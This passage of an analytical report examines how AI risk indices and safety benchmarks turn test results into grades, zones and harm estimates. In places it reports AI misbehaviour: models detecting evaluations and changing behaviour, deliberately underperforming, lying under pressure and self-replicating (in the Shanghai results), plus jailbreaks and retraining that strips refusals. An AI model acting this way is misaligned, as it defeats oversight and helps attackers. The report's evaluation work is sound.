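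### Version 2.0 and the severalfold rise

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk monitoring platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, the company announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". The announcement's headline and short summary don't identify the threshold or the models, or explain how the method changed. They give no basis for comparing the new values with those of 2025.

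A rise of that size would be a sharp break from the earlier trend. If "severalfold" means at least a tripling, the loss-of-control index would have needed 2.7 years to rise that much at its previous rate of 50% a year, and the cyber index about four years at 31%. The August announcement came less than a year after the end of the period that the first report covered. Either the riskiest models became much more dangerous in that time, or the new method produced some of the increase.

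Some outside evidence suggests that the danger was growing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted time for capability assessments. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their cyber capabilities. This evidence supports a real increase in capability, but it can't show how many times higher a risk index should be.

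A threshold can also make an index jump through arithmetic alone. If an index counted only the part of a Capability Score above 60, a model that improved from 62 to 70 would go from 2 to 10 on the index, a fivefold rise for a gain of 8 points. Such a rule could be sensible if models below the threshold add almost nothing to what attackers can already do. But the fivefold rise would not by itself show that the danger had grown fivefold, because the ratio depends on where the evaluator put the threshold. It is not clear from the announcement whether version 2.0 has such a rule.

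Running the same models through both versions would separate the two causes. If a 2025 model scored 30 under the old version and 90 under the new one, and the riskiest 2026 model scored 99 under the new one, the change of method would account for a tripling of the score and the newer model for a further 10% increase. Without models scored under both versions, it is safest to compare models only within version 2.0 and to treat the 2025 percentages as a separate series.

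Some breaks of this kind are hard to avoid because the best models of 2025 already scored close to the maximum on WMDP-Cyber and the vulnerability test. Switching to harder tests lowers every model's score at once, as when Artificial Analysis' revision lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score.

### Does risk rise with capability?

The Risk Pareto Frontier assumes that risk rises with capability when safety is held fixed, and falls as safety improves when capability is held fixed. The first assumption seems right as a broad tendency, since a model can't give dangerous help it is unable to produce, but it is less reliable for any particular gain in test scores.

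An improvement in a model helps an attacker only if it removes an obstacle the attacker faces. If a group already understands DNA sequences but has no laboratory, a model that reads sequences better adds little. A model that beats experts on BioLP-Bench is more worrying because failed experiments are a practical obstacle, though the model only gives advice and somebody else still has to do the work. In cyber offence, a model can carry out more of the attack itself, so a higher test score probably leads more directly to harm. But a Capability Score does not count any benefit to defenders.

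Limiting a model to a few trusted partners also lowers the chance of misuse, but it doesn't change the model's Capability Score or Safety Score. Two models could therefore have identical scores even if one is available only to a hundred vetted organisations and the other to any paying customer.

Greater capability may also make safety harder to measure. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour between the two. If more capable models are better at this, their Safety Scores will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use, and the Risk Index will understate their risk. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the same report's warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

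### Safeguards that an attacker can remove

The second assumption holds only while the safeguards stay in place, and a jailbreak can defeat them even if the model never leaves its developer's servers. As with EuroSafeAI's averages, a model with a high score can still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If StrongReject recorded the share of attacks that fail, and each of the 31 methods worked a fifth of the time, the model would score 80, but someone who tried them all would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.8³¹ = 0.999, if the attempts were independent). Hiscott and colleagues report that before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, for the model's cyber capabilities within hours. OpenAI says it has addressed them.

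Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder case because a user can retrain them to stop refusing, much as retraining undid unlearning in Li and colleagues' tests. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because they can then publish the altered copy for everyone else.

Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models had broadly similar capability and safety in 2025, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary. Similar scores don't imply similar risk, because attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. If the three invented models lost their safeguards and each Safety Score fell to 0, the product of capability and failure rate would rise from 27 to 90 for A, from 33 to 55 for B and from 20 to 50 for C. A's would rise the most in proportion because A had the highest Safety Score. An index calculated as if open-weight models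 keep their safeguards therefore underestimates risk by the largest proportion for the models with the highest Safety Scores.

Losing safeguards can also change which models are on the frontier. If A were the only open-weight model and lost its safeguards, it would be more capable and less safe than B and C, and would be the only model left on the frontier. If only C lost its safeguards, it would join A and B on the frontier.

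Safeguards on open-weight models still have some use, because many people use these models through a website or an app, where the refusals still work, and a casual user may never look for an altered copy. An evaluator could publish two risk values for each open-weight model. One, measured on the model as released, would describe the risk from casual users. The other, measured after a fixed amount of retraining meant to remove the model's refusals, would describe the risk from determined attackers.

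The similarity that Concordia AI found did not extend to biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. It is unclear from the summary whether they scored lower on capability, safety or both. Lower capability would make these models less dangerous whoever used them, whereas lower safety would make them more dangerous in casual use but make little difference to an attacker who intended to remove the safeguards anyway.

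## Grades and zones in place of a number: AILuminate, the AI Safety Index and the Shanghai framework

The CAIS, EuroSafeAI and Concordia AI indices give each model a number, while some evaluators use a few ordered bands instead. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. The Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Banded results depend heavily on where the evaluator sets the boundaries.

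### How AILuminate turns a percentage into a grade

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots with single prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and specialised advice. A group of language models marks each response as violating the benchmark's written standard or not, and people check a small share of the marks. The system's score S is the percentage of responses that violate the standard:

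S = unsafe responses / all responses × 100%

A higher S already means more risk, so it needs no inversion. Most grades depend on S*, the system's score divided by that of a reference system:

S* = S of the system / S of the reference

The table gives the cut-offs, and what they amount to if the reference system's score is 2%.

| Grade | Condition | Unsafe responses, with the reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|
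| Excellent | S under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute cut-off, and the systems of the time did not reach it. The other grades are relative to what is currently achievable. For example, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that Good means a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot, given the state of the art.

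To set the reference, MLCommons looks at "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better, which shows that the grade is achievable.

A system's grade can change even if the system stays the same. Suppose the two best accessible systems give unsafe responses 1.2% and 2.0% of the time, which puts the reference at 2.0%. A commercial chatbot with a rate of 2.4% then has an S* of 1.2 and earns Good. If another developer later releases a small open model with a rate of 0.8%, the best two rates become 0.8% and 1.2%. The reference therefore falls to 1.2%, the chatbot's S* rises to 2.0 and its grade drops to Fair.

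In this example, the newcomer displaces the old reference without becoming the new one. The chatbot would have had the same S* if the newcomer had scored 0.01%, so a single outstanding model can't lower the reference below the previous best score. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise expectations. That is a reasonable aim for a product standard, but grades from different years may not be comparable as a result. MLCommons requires developers who publish their results to give the version number and mark results from retired versions as obsolete.

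If the reference ever fell to 0.2%, Very Good would disappear, because half of 0.2% is already the cut-off for Excellent.

### Cut-offs that follow what models can do

The working group behind the benchmark's 2024 trial version, v0.5, considered three ways to set the cut-offs. Absolute cut-offs, such as calling a system high-risk if a quarter of its responses are unsafe, are easy to understand, but the group saw little evidence for where to set them. Grading by rank is easy to calculate, but it penalises a safe system in a strong field and depends on which other systems take the test. Comparison with a reference model ties grades to something achievable and lets the cut-offs differ between hazards. The group chose a fixed 0.1% cut-off for the best grade and ratios to the reference model for the rest. Version 1.0 uses the same method with somewhat different ratios.

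The cut-offs differ between hazards, but they depend on how well the reference model handles each hazard, not on how serious the hazard is. In v0.5, the reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.5% of prompts about violent crime and 0.9% of those about child sexual exploitation. The worst grade began at four times the reference model's rate, so a system reached it at 2.0% for violent crime and 3.6% for child sexual exploitation. The threshold was therefore more lenient for child sexual exploitation, even though the working group had named child abuse material as an extreme risk when it discussed why absolute thresholds would have to vary.

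Version 1.0 also changed how the overall grade is calculated. The trial version gave a system the lowest of its hazard grades, to avoid overstating its safety. Version 1.0 pools all the responses and grades the overall rate of unsafe responses. Suppose the 12 categories have equal numbers of prompts and the reference has a rate of 1% in each. A system that gives unsafe responses to 6% of prompts about weapons and 0.6% of the rest has an overall rate of (6 + 11 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.05%. It earns Good overall and Poor on weapons. MLCommons publishes both grades, but a buyer who reads only the overall grade will miss the Poor grade on weapons.

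### Errors in the marking

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the marking models the largest source of error they have observed, and warn that a system's margin of error can span several grades. MLCommons designed the marking to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference scores have the same bias, which substantially reduces its effect on the grades.

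This is only partly right, because false alarms add to both scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose the markers catch every unsafe response but also flag 1% of the safe ones. A reference system with a true rate of 1% then scores 1.99%, and a system with a true rate of 3% scores 3.97%. The second system should get Poor for a true ratio of 3, but it gets Fair because the measured ratio is just under 2. A system with a true rate of 0.4% scores about 1.40%, so its ratio is 0.70 and it gets Good instead of Very Good. False alarms therefore move grades towards the middle. At this error rate, even a system that never gave an unsafe response would score 1% and miss Excellent.

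A system can also get a low S without good judgement. In a pilot test that combined text with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. Like the CAIS index, the formula doesn't penalise blanket refusal, although MLCommons' rules discourage developers from tuning a system to refuse selectively on the benchmark's topics.

The prompts don't represent a skilled attacker either. In a related study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

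### The AI Safety Index: benchmarks as evidence for a panel

Benchmark scores are only part of the evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's company grades. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Benchmark comparisons between models appear in one domain, Current Harms, where they are four of the nine indicators. The other five cover safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.

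On three of the four benchmark indicators, scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is safer. Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests, including HarmBench and a test of social bias. AIR-Bench, the refusal benchmark that Yu and colleagues examined, has 5,694 tests. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness and ethics. On the fourth indicator, the CAIS average, lower is safer. The institute printed each set of scores in its original direction, labelled the CAIS average accordingly, and left the reviewers to interpret the difference.

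| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B− |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C− |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D− |
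| Meta | none | none | none | none | D− |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

The reviewers combined these columns by judgment, without a formula. Each reviewer looked at all the evidence for a domain, decided how much weight to give each indicator and chose a letter grade from A+ to F. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

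The grades depended heavily on evidence other than benchmark scores. Alibaba's model did better than Google DeepMind's on all four benchmarks, but Google DeepMind received the higher grade. Reviewers gave xAI an F, although its benchmark scores resemble Google DeepMind's and its CAIS result is about 10 points better. They graded Meta without any scores for its current model. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out how many points of HELM Safety, if any, would make up for a bad privacy policy.

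A human reviewer who notices a doubtful benchmark figure can discount it, while a fixed formula would put it straight into the index. Two of Google DeepMind's figures look doubtful. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 is the mean of four tests and leaves out a score of 0.00 on the social-bias test. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70. That test requires an exact match with the expected answer, so the zero may well come from the format of the model's answers. The company's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores listed with it, which run from 0.81 to 0.85, so it can't be an ordinary average of them.

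Experts can also weigh evidence that has no natural score, such as a lawsuit over a death. The institute wants readers to treat benchmark performance as a minimum rather than a full picture, because many harms are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. However, another panel might grade the same evidence differently, and a company can't tell exactly what it would need to improve.

Letter grades hide differences in the overall scores. OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 both earn a C, while Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the grade-point scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and dropped from the C+ it had in the previous edition. If five reviewers had graded each domain, one of them could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's grade from C to C+ in two of the six domains (2 × 0.3 / 5 / 6 = 0.02).

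Rounding to letters also introduces error when someone averages the grades. OpenAI's six domain grades are C+, C, C+, D+, C and B−, which average 2.10. The institute's own figure is 0.18 higher because it averages the domain scores before converting them to letters.

### Where the Shanghai lines came from

The Shanghai report assigns an action to each zone. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its development or deployment should stop until the risk has come down.

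The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes balancing advances in capability with advances in safety. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous assurance. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI then developed yellow and red lines in a joint framework. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to one. Analysts consider the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm.

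The lines are therefore based on descriptions of harm, not on the spread of test scores. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework prescribes WMDP's biology questions and LAB-Bench as tests for this red line, but somebody still has to decide which scores would mean that a model had lowered the barriers. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models were close to the ceiling on both tests, so a yellow model would be hard to separate from a red one even with a well-placed cut-off.

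The lab tested 18 models, all available by 10 July 2025. The table shows that the evidence for a zone varies greatly between areas.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises and carrying out attacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the set goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
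| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting experiments, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

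A yellow result can thus reflect what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or both. In biology and chemistry, the lab couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, but it wanted more detailed threat modelling before going further. A single-number index would have required a value for those models despite this uncertainty.

### A safety score made from a capability test

The cyber results show how the lab calculates capability and safety. For capability, it applies min-max rescaling to each benchmark and then averages two groups of tests with equal weight:

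capability = 0.5 × average of the general tests + 0.5 × average of the cybersecurity tests

The general tests cover skills such as coding, reasoning and mathematics, and the cybersecurity tests cover specialist knowledge. Min-max values depend on which models are included, so these scores can't be compared directly with those from a later edition.

The safety score for the hacking exercises is one minus the model's success rate on CyBench's 40 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% of them, so its safety score is 0.75. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22.5%, one task fewer, and scores 0.775. Llama 3.1 8B solved none and gets the maximum score of 1.

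The lab plots the two scores against each other and finds that more capable models have lower safety scores. It describes this as an inherent trade-off between capability and safety in this kind of test. But CyBench also measures capability, and Concordia AI counts it towards its Capability Score. Skill at coding and reasoning helps a model solve hacking exercises, so a safety score that reverses the CyBench result will almost certainly fall as general ability rises. The finding shows that hacking skill rises with general skill. Only a behaviour test could show whether capable models are also more willing to help a criminal.

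Reversing CyBench scores makes sense if the aim is to measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Calling the result a capability risk would be clearer, because a reader who sees a perfect safety score for Llama 3.1 8B may assume that the model refuses malicious requests.

All the models stayed below the yellow line for cyber offence in 2025. But by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working exploits without human guidance. The Shanghai lab updated its assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), so the 2025 zones are best read as a record of that year's models.

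### What bands gain and what they lose

The best argument for bands is that people use safety results to make decisions with few options. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's overall grade for non-technical users deciding whether to release or buy a system. Such a user gains little from knowing that S* is 1.13 rather than 1.17, and the marking isn't accurate enough to support the difference. A regulator who must allow or stop a model also needs a cutoff, whatever scale the evaluator chose.

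Bands can also have thresholds tied to harm. As with the WMDP threshold that Li and colleagues suggested, equal gains in score needn't be equally dangerous, and a threshold can mark the point where a model begins to give usable advice. Of the three schemes, only the Shanghai framework is a real attempt at this. AILuminate's ratios depend on what small open models achieve, and its 0.1% is an ideal, not an estimate of tolerable harm. Even the Shanghai thresholds can't be matched to test scores without evidence about real use.

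Grades and zones hide differences that a number would show. With AILuminate's reference at 2%, a chatbot with 1.1% unsafe responses and one with 2.9% both earn Good, although the second rate is more than two and a half times the first. Poor has no upper limit, so it covers both 6% and 60%. The Shanghai lab noticed that cyber safety scores were gradually declining in newer models, but all of those models were in the green zone. Anyone who followed only the zones would have missed this decline, even though the zones are meant to give early warning of such trends.

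Bands don't remove sampling error either. A small error usually leaves the grade unchanged in the middle of a band, but near an edge it can move a system into a different grade. For example, if a test has 2,000 prompts and the reference is fixed at 2%, Fair begins at 3%. If the test were repeated with new prompts, a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would almost always get Good, while one with a true rate of 2.9% would get Fair about 40% of the time.

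Combining bands can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose two hazards have equal numbers of prompts and the same reference score. System A has an S* of 0.6 on one and 1.6 on the other, and system B has 1.4 on both. A earns one Good and one Fair, and B earns two Goods. B looks safer, but A produces about a fifth fewer unsafe responses in total. AILuminate avoids this in its overall grade by pooling responses before it assigns a band, but a buyer who counts up the hazard grades could still choose the less safe system.

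Developers may also respond to the grade boundaries. A company whose chatbot has an S* of 1.6 can gain a grade with a small improvement, while one at 1.4 would have to cut its unsafe responses by almost two thirds to reach Very Good. The second company therefore has little reason to make a modest improvement, even though it might protect as many people as the first company's would.

Publishing the score and its margin of error beside each band would deal with much of this. An evaluator could also report "Good or Fair" when the margin crosses the boundary between them, as the Shanghai lab in effect did for biology. The result would be less simple for a buyer, but only where the evidence doesn't support a simple answer.

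## From a benchmark rate to an estimate of harm

Drawing a line between yellow and red, or interpreting a number between 0 and 1, requires evidence about how much harm a score implies. Safety engineers describe risk by how likely a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be. A benchmark rate measures how often a model fails when somebody makes a certain kind of request, which is only part of the likelihood.

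Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Of the few that grade severity, most use the designers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for the grades. Yu and colleagues want evaluators to call such results "observed rates" and to reserve "probability" for estimates calibrated to real use. They propose this formula:

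expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence covers everything between the test and the harm, such as how common the request is. The factors multiply because a failure that nobody triggers does no harm, however serious it would have been.

### How often people ask

Yu and colleagues apply the prevalence part of the formula to refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark. They take the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to a chatbot. The table gives their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in failures per million requests of all kinds.

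| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,500 |

For sexual content, the calculation is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, where the multiplication is correct. The summary table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content.) Haiku fails about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm when judged by refusal rates alone, and about a thousand times as often after allowing for prevalence.

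This calibration preserves the ranking of models within each kind of request but can change their overall ranking, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. Averaged over the four kinds, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. But Opus refused only 69% of the requests for sexual content, against Llama's 80%. The expected failures add up to about 20,000 per million requests for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, which makes Opus the riskier model.

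These totals depend on a rough match between two datasets. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not represent users in general. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, but many real requests for sexual content may be milder than anything a model is supposed to refuse in AIR 2024. If so, some of the 11,500 responses counted as failures are ordinary answers to mild requests.

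Weighting failures by prevalence alone also understates the risk of rare disasters. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be too rare to show up in a million conversations, so they would get almost no weight. One self-harm failure would have to be about a thousand times as serious as one sexual-content failure for the two categories to contribute equally to Haiku's expected harm. An evaluator may well believe that it is, but has to include that difference in severity in the formula.

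### From a failure to a loss

Yu and colleagues show how severity enters the calculation by estimating what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five factors to get the estimate.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of jailbreak attempts for copyrighted material that succeed on HarmBench | 0.6% |
| Share of real requests that use a jailbreak | 1% |
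| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. They present it as an illustration of the method, not a forecast, and several inputs are clearly stand-ins. The 1% covers all jailbreaks, most of which may have nothing to do with copyright. The 0.2% is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, so it is based only on infringements a copyright owner has already noticed, and few owners see what a chatbot writes in a private conversation. Both choices probably make the estimate too high.

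The damages figure, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Yu and colleagues average the logarithms of court awards, which gives a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards raise a great deal. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award. The expected loss then rises from $14,000 to about $180,000 at the same benchmark rate.

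A second example from the same paper concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. Yu and colleagues estimate the number of conversations on each platform, then weight poor responses by the severity of the situation. They base severity on the action levels of a clinical assessment scale. Experts helped them convert these levels from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the lowest level that calls for action, rather than three times as much.

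In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated 20 or so times as many of these conversations, so its estimated burden per conversation was about a third lower.

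A public health agency deciding which company to approach first would want the total burden, while a school choosing a chatbot would want the burden per conversation, because the number of teenagers using ChatGPT elsewhere doesn't affect the risk to its own pupils. An index with an undisclosed adjustment for market share would therefore mislead the school.

### Asking experts what a test result means

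Counting real requests works for common harms, but there are few records of how often a model helps a criminal group break into a company. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, used expert judgement instead. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), asked cybersecurity experts what a model's performance on Cybench implies about one step of an attack. Cybench is the set of 40 hacking exercises that Concordia AI and the Shanghai lab also use.

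In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing messages to a large American company. The experts estimated the chance that the group, once inside, would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% for a group without a language model. The experts considered five Cybench exercises, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one its model could solve.

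The procedure follows a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studied the exercise and wrote down an estimate, then saw and discussed the other experts' estimates before revising their own. The organisers combined the revised estimates mathematically and did not ask for a consensus. The experts had 15 minutes for each exercise.

According to the combined estimates, the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. That range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the hardest exercise, the three remaining experts in group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in group B both gave 38%.

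Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such exercises would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that an exercise is an isolated problem, whereas real malware has to cope with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups disagree about what exercise results imply for real attacks, so running more exercises wouldn't settle the question.

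The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. One expert in group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing two colleagues' higher figures, and one in group B cut an estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%. Only five experts were left by the end, so the result could have been quite different if the organisers had grouped them another way. Some participants also felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimates each time.

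Exercises that took longer to solve didn't always show a more useful skill. One expert gave the group a 45% chance with a model that could solve a 42-minute exercise, but only 40% with one that could solve a two-hour exercise, because the longer exercise seemed more tedious than creative. A formula that converted the percentage of exercises solved into risk wouldn't account for this.

### Where refusals enter the calculation

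The experts assumed that the attackers had full use of the model, either because they had got past its refusals or because they had downloaded it. Their figures therefore describe capability alone. To include behaviour, an evaluator needs the chance that attackers get access to the dangerous capabilities:

chance of success = access × success with the model + (1 − access) × success without it

The average of the five final estimates for the hardest exercise is 58%. If attackers get past the refusals 10% of the time, their chance of success is 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.283, or 28.3%. The chance is 58% if they always get past the refusals and 25% if they never do, since they can still write malware by themselves.

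Hazardous-capability tests help estimate how much the model could help an attacker, and behaviour tests help estimate how much of that help would get past the model's refusals. The estimated chance of access has to account for an attacker who keeps trying.

### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI extended the approach from one step to whole attacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the annual damage in dollars:

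annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each one. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), states that a direct mapping from capability to risk would be preferable, but that experts still have to supply the numbers from their own judgement, as they do in the nuclear industry.

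The team linked each factor either to Cybench or to BountyBench, which tests AI systems on 40 real software vulnerabilities. It rejected most other cyber benchmarks it looked at, often because they used multiple-choice questions, which the team considers unrealistic, or relied on language models for marking. The input to the risk models is the hardest task an AI system can complete, so an evaluator never has to decide what a score of 0.6 means in general.

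Nine experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, over two rounds. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then drew values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

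The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems that could solve all the tasks increased it further. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, so a benchmark that measures only attackers' chances of success would miss much of the effect. Later systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos, probably far exceed the October 2025 estimates.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so halving all three would cut the total to an eighth. The human and simulated estimates of the increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

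Simulated experts may not always lean towards caution. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as substitutes for expert panels, cites earlier work in which simulated ratings of scenarios were biased upwards and correlated only moderately with human ratings.

In two of the nine results, those for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, AI reduces the expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable assistant could slow down or mislead a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the estimate for the typical case stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

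The largest increase with the October 2025 systems was in amateur phishing, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a persuasive message. The simulated experts cited existing models' ability to write personalised emails, information that must have come from outside the benchmarks. In a discussion under the post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic of SaferAI's method suggests that experts would do better to estimate the outcome directly from a detailed description of the model. SaferAI concedes that some experts found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate, and plans to add other evidence, such as incident records and more realistic tests.

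Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which factor they disagree about, something a single index score wouldn't show.

### Uplift

These estimates differ from an accuracy score because they are compared with a 25% baseline. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Suppose two models both score 90% on WMDP, and novices with a search engine can complete 40% of a harmless laboratory task chosen to resemble a dangerous one. If they complete 44% with one model and 80% with the other, the models pose very different risks despite their identical scores. A model with a high score adds little risk if people can already find and use the answers easily.

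Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift with the ratio

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. The comparison requires testing people with only ordinary tools such as web search, people with the model, and the model alone. The last test shows whether users contribute anything or merely pass on the model's output.

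If people can't do the task without AI, the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. However, a small study could raise this flag by chance. If 5% of people could succeed unaided, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 unaided participants did, and a single success in the group using AI would then make U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety.

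Evaluators can also set the wrong priorities if they rely on the ratio alone. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% gives a U of 10, while raising it from 40% to 80% gives a U of 2. With the same number of attempts, the second change adds about 44 times as many successful attacks. An evaluator needs the difference between the two rates as well as the ratio to estimate harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that U allows comparisons across tasks because it has no unit, whether the underlying measure is accuracy, speed or a quality score. The argument holds for speed, which has a natural zero. It is less safe for quality ratings, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts, as it does with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

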